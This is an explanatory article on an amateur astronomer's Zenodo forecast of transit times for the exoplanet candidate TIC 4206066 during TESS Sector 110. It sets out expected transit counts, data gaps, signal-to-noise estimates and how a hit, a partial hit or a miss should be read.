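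TESS very rarely changes its plan for a single object. It did so in January 2026 for the comet 3I/ATLAS, and the TESS Users Committee (2026), which advises the mission, recommended a strict standard for any similar campaign. A discretionary target is a much smaller request. MIT can accept up to 500 two-minute targets per sector under the discretionary scheme, which the committee described as "regularly undersubscribed". One earlier programme covered 14,838 stars.

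The approval is therefore weak evidence for a planet. The reviewers presumably thought the star was worth a few pixels of data, but MIT does not say that they repeat the applicant's analysis or judge whether a candidate is real.

Rabtsevych told Wright that many people had started searching TESS data for planets since his post on X. The target list fits this. None of the 13 programmes numbered 87 to 99 mentions a planet candidate in its title, but six of the seven programmes after his do, and the seventh is for a TESS Object of Interest (TOI). The list doesn't show whether those applicants had read his thread or used AI.

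### The forecast on Zenodo

In the week of 5 October, Rabtsevych posted on Zenodo the times at which the star should dim during the observation if a planet is orbiting it. Zenodo dates its records, so readers can verify that the forecast preceded the observation. Wright links to the record, but neither Wright nor Darth Sahara gives the times or their uncertainties. It's also unclear from the press reports whether the forecast covers the 11.13-day signal.

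The only quoted test of success is Rabtsevych's remark on X about whether the star "dims on time". He added, "If it doesn't, I'll post that too." A stricter criterion would define "on time" in minutes, set a minimum depth for the average dip, and specify how to treat transits that fall in gaps in the data. Without such rules, a dip that comes 40 minutes late could be called either a success or a failure afterwards.

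The forecast should be accurate enough for a strict rule. If each of the three archived data sets gives a transit time to within 10 minutes, as in the hold-out example, a line fitted to all three predicts a transit in mid-November 2026 to within about 11 minutes. The hardest hold-out prediction had an error of 43 minutes. The new forecast is easier because the transit comes only about 107 orbits after the latest archived data, so an error in the period has little time to build up.

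### What TESS should have recorded

MIT's *Observation Sector 110* confirms the dates, which span 26 days. That is long enough for eight transits with a 3.18-day period, or nine if the first comes within about 13 hours of the start. With an 11.13-day period, there should be two transits, or possibly three.

Some transits may be missing from the data, because TESS now sends data to Earth about every seven days and a two-hour transit can easily fall in one of the breaks. NASA's *Sector 91 Information* gives a realistic figure for an ordinary sector. A bad sector can lose much more. TESS interrupted Sector 99 for about a week around the comet observation, and NASA recorded only 19.98 days of science data for it.

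| Data collected | Average transits at 3.18 days | Average transits at 11.13 days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 days, no gaps | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| 23.1 days, as in Sector 91 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| 20.0 days, as in Sector 99 | 6.3 | 1.8 |

Other transits in November could be unusable if they coincide with stray light like that in Sector 98. According to NASA's *Sector 98 Information*, light from the Earth reached camera 1 near the beginning of each orbit, and moonlight affected cameras 1 and 2 for part of the time. The star is probably in the field of one of these cameras, because Sectors 98 and 110 overlap mainly there.

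Even so, the data should be good enough to test the 3.18-day signal. If the star is as quiet as estimated earlier, eight transits would give the average depth to within about 20 parts per million. A dip of 230 parts per million, a slightly cautious figure for a K dwarf, would then have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 11. With six transits, the ratio would still be about 10.

### What two-minute measurements add

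The two-minute data don't contain much more light than the full-frame images, because the spacecraft makes both by adding together two-second exposures, only in batches of different lengths. The average depth of a two-hour dip should be about equally precise with either.

Shorter batches show the edges of a transit better. A planet of 1.4 Earth radii would take two to three minutes to move fully onto this star's disc, and a 200-second image blurs that movement. In principle, the shape of the edges helps distinguish a planet from a companion star that only grazes the disc, which produces a more V-shaped dip. But by the same noise estimate, each two-minute measurement is uncertain by about 440 parts per million, nearly twice the depth of the dip, so eight transits wouldn't be enough to show the edges clearly.

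The official processing is probably more useful. NASA says that for two-minute targets, the mission's software subtracts the background light, chooses the best pixels around the star, corrects for instrument errors and searches the result for transits. The mission calibrates the full-frame images but leaves others to subtract the background and choose the best pixels for each star. TIC 4206066 will therefore have a new light curve made without Rabtsevych or his agents. If the signal is as strong as estimated, the official search should also find it without using his period or forecast.

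### Why a forecast is stronger than a hold-out test

The hold-out test used data that Rabtsevych had already seen, and it depended on him hiding them properly from Claude Code. Nobody had the November measurements in early October, so they could not leak into the forecast.

He also couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the answer. With archived data, a person can change the smoothing window after a disappointing result and try again, often without thinking of it as cheating. The forecast fixes the times in advance, and the request to MIT names only one star, so he can't quietly replace it with another that did better. (He could still choose how to process the new light curve, but other people can process it too.)

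Tripp's test on GJ 774 with the 2026 data falls between the two. It is a good test, but readers have to take Tripp's word that those data played no part in choosing the star, whereas they can check the date on Rabtsevych's forecast.

If the dips repeating every 3.18 days were only noise, the new data would have about a 1 in 740 chance of reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 at the predicted times. A real signal of the expected strength would almost always reach that ratio. If someone had thought noise and a real signal equally likely beforehand, the odds of a real signal would then be about 740 to 1 if the data reached it.

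A dip at the predicted time would do almost nothing to distinguish a planet from a pair of eclipsing stars, because their eclipses are just as regular. The November observation can settle only whether the star dims regularly, although PCWPlus.hu called it the decisive step.

The dip at GJ 774 appeared on time in 2026, but the planet remains unvalidated. Tripp says that brightness measurements from a ground-based telescope able to separate the system's two stars would test the fainter star directly.

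### What a hit, a partial hit and a miss would mean

A clear hit would be an average dip at the predicted times with about the same depth and duration as in the archived data. Noise would then no longer be a reasonable explanation, and an instrument fault would be very unlikely. The usual way to check the timing is to subtract the calculated time of each transit from the observed time. *A Refined Orbital Period for TOI-4479 b from an Extended TESS Baseline* (Zhu, 2026) does this for 66 transits spread over 982 orbits. The differences scatter around zero if the forecast is right, but drift steadily away from zero if the period is slightly wrong.

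Seeing the dip at the predicted time would also make the next observations easier to plan, because observers need accurate transit times to know when to look. The dip is too shallow for most ground-based telescopes to measure, but they can watch the faint stars nearby. If one of those stars dims by half whenever TIC 4206066 dims, it is almost certainly the cause. Observers in the TESS Follow-Up Program do this kind of work.

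Some possible causes of a partial hit are harmless. Each dip should be only about four times as large as its uncertainty, so roughly one in six would measure less than three times its uncertainty by chance. One or two weak dips out of eight would be normal. The average depth can also vary a little. At GJ 774, the 2026 dip was somewhat shallower than the average across all the data, but the two agreed within the uncertainties.

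But if the light curve stayed completely flat through three or four well-observed transit times in a row, there would be serious doubt about the planet, since a planet on a regular orbit doesn't skip transits. An average depth of 100 parts per million instead of 230 would also count against it. The original search might have picked out unusually deep noise, or the archived light curves might have been smoothed badly. Dips that all came an hour late would suggest an error in the period. A second planet's gravity can also shift transit times, but for planets this small the shift would probably be no more than a few minutes.

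The 3.18-day dips could also appear without the 11.13-day dips, which would strengthen the first candidate and greatly weaken the second. But with only two or three chances to see the longer signal, its absence would be less conclusive, especially if one of those chances fell in a gap in the data.

A clear miss would mean good data at most of the predicted times and an average dip close to zero. With an uncertainty of 20 parts per million, that result would rule out a dip of 230 parts per million. A planet wouldn't disappear in a year, and its orbit would usually take decades or longer to tilt enough to stop the transits. The archived signal would therefore probably have come from noise or the processing.

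Before accepting a miss, someone should check the forecast for mistakes. Astronomers record TESS times in a system based on Julian days, which begin at noon, so a careless conversion to calendar dates could make every prediction wrong by 12 hours. Someone could check for this by searching the new data for a dip that repeats every 3.18 days at other times. But that would be a new search, with about 38 separate two-hour positions to try in each orbit. Noise would produce a ratio of 3 in at least one of them about 5% of the time, so a dip found this way would have to be stronger than one at the predicted time to count.

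### No result by early December

The observing window closed on 26 November 2026. By 6 December, no report of the outcome had appeared under either spelling of Rabtsevych's name, the star's number or the sector's number. The lack of a report by then doesn't indicate what the outcome was, because the data may not have been public yet. NASA's *Observing dates* says that data from a sector typically reach the public archive within a month of the sector's end and must be there within two months. For Sector 110, those dates are around 26 December 2026 and 26 January 2027.

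MIT gives applicants no period of exclusive access to the data. It releases data for discretionary targets with the rest of the sector, so anyone with the Zenodo forecast can compare it with the new light curve as soon as Rabtsevych can.
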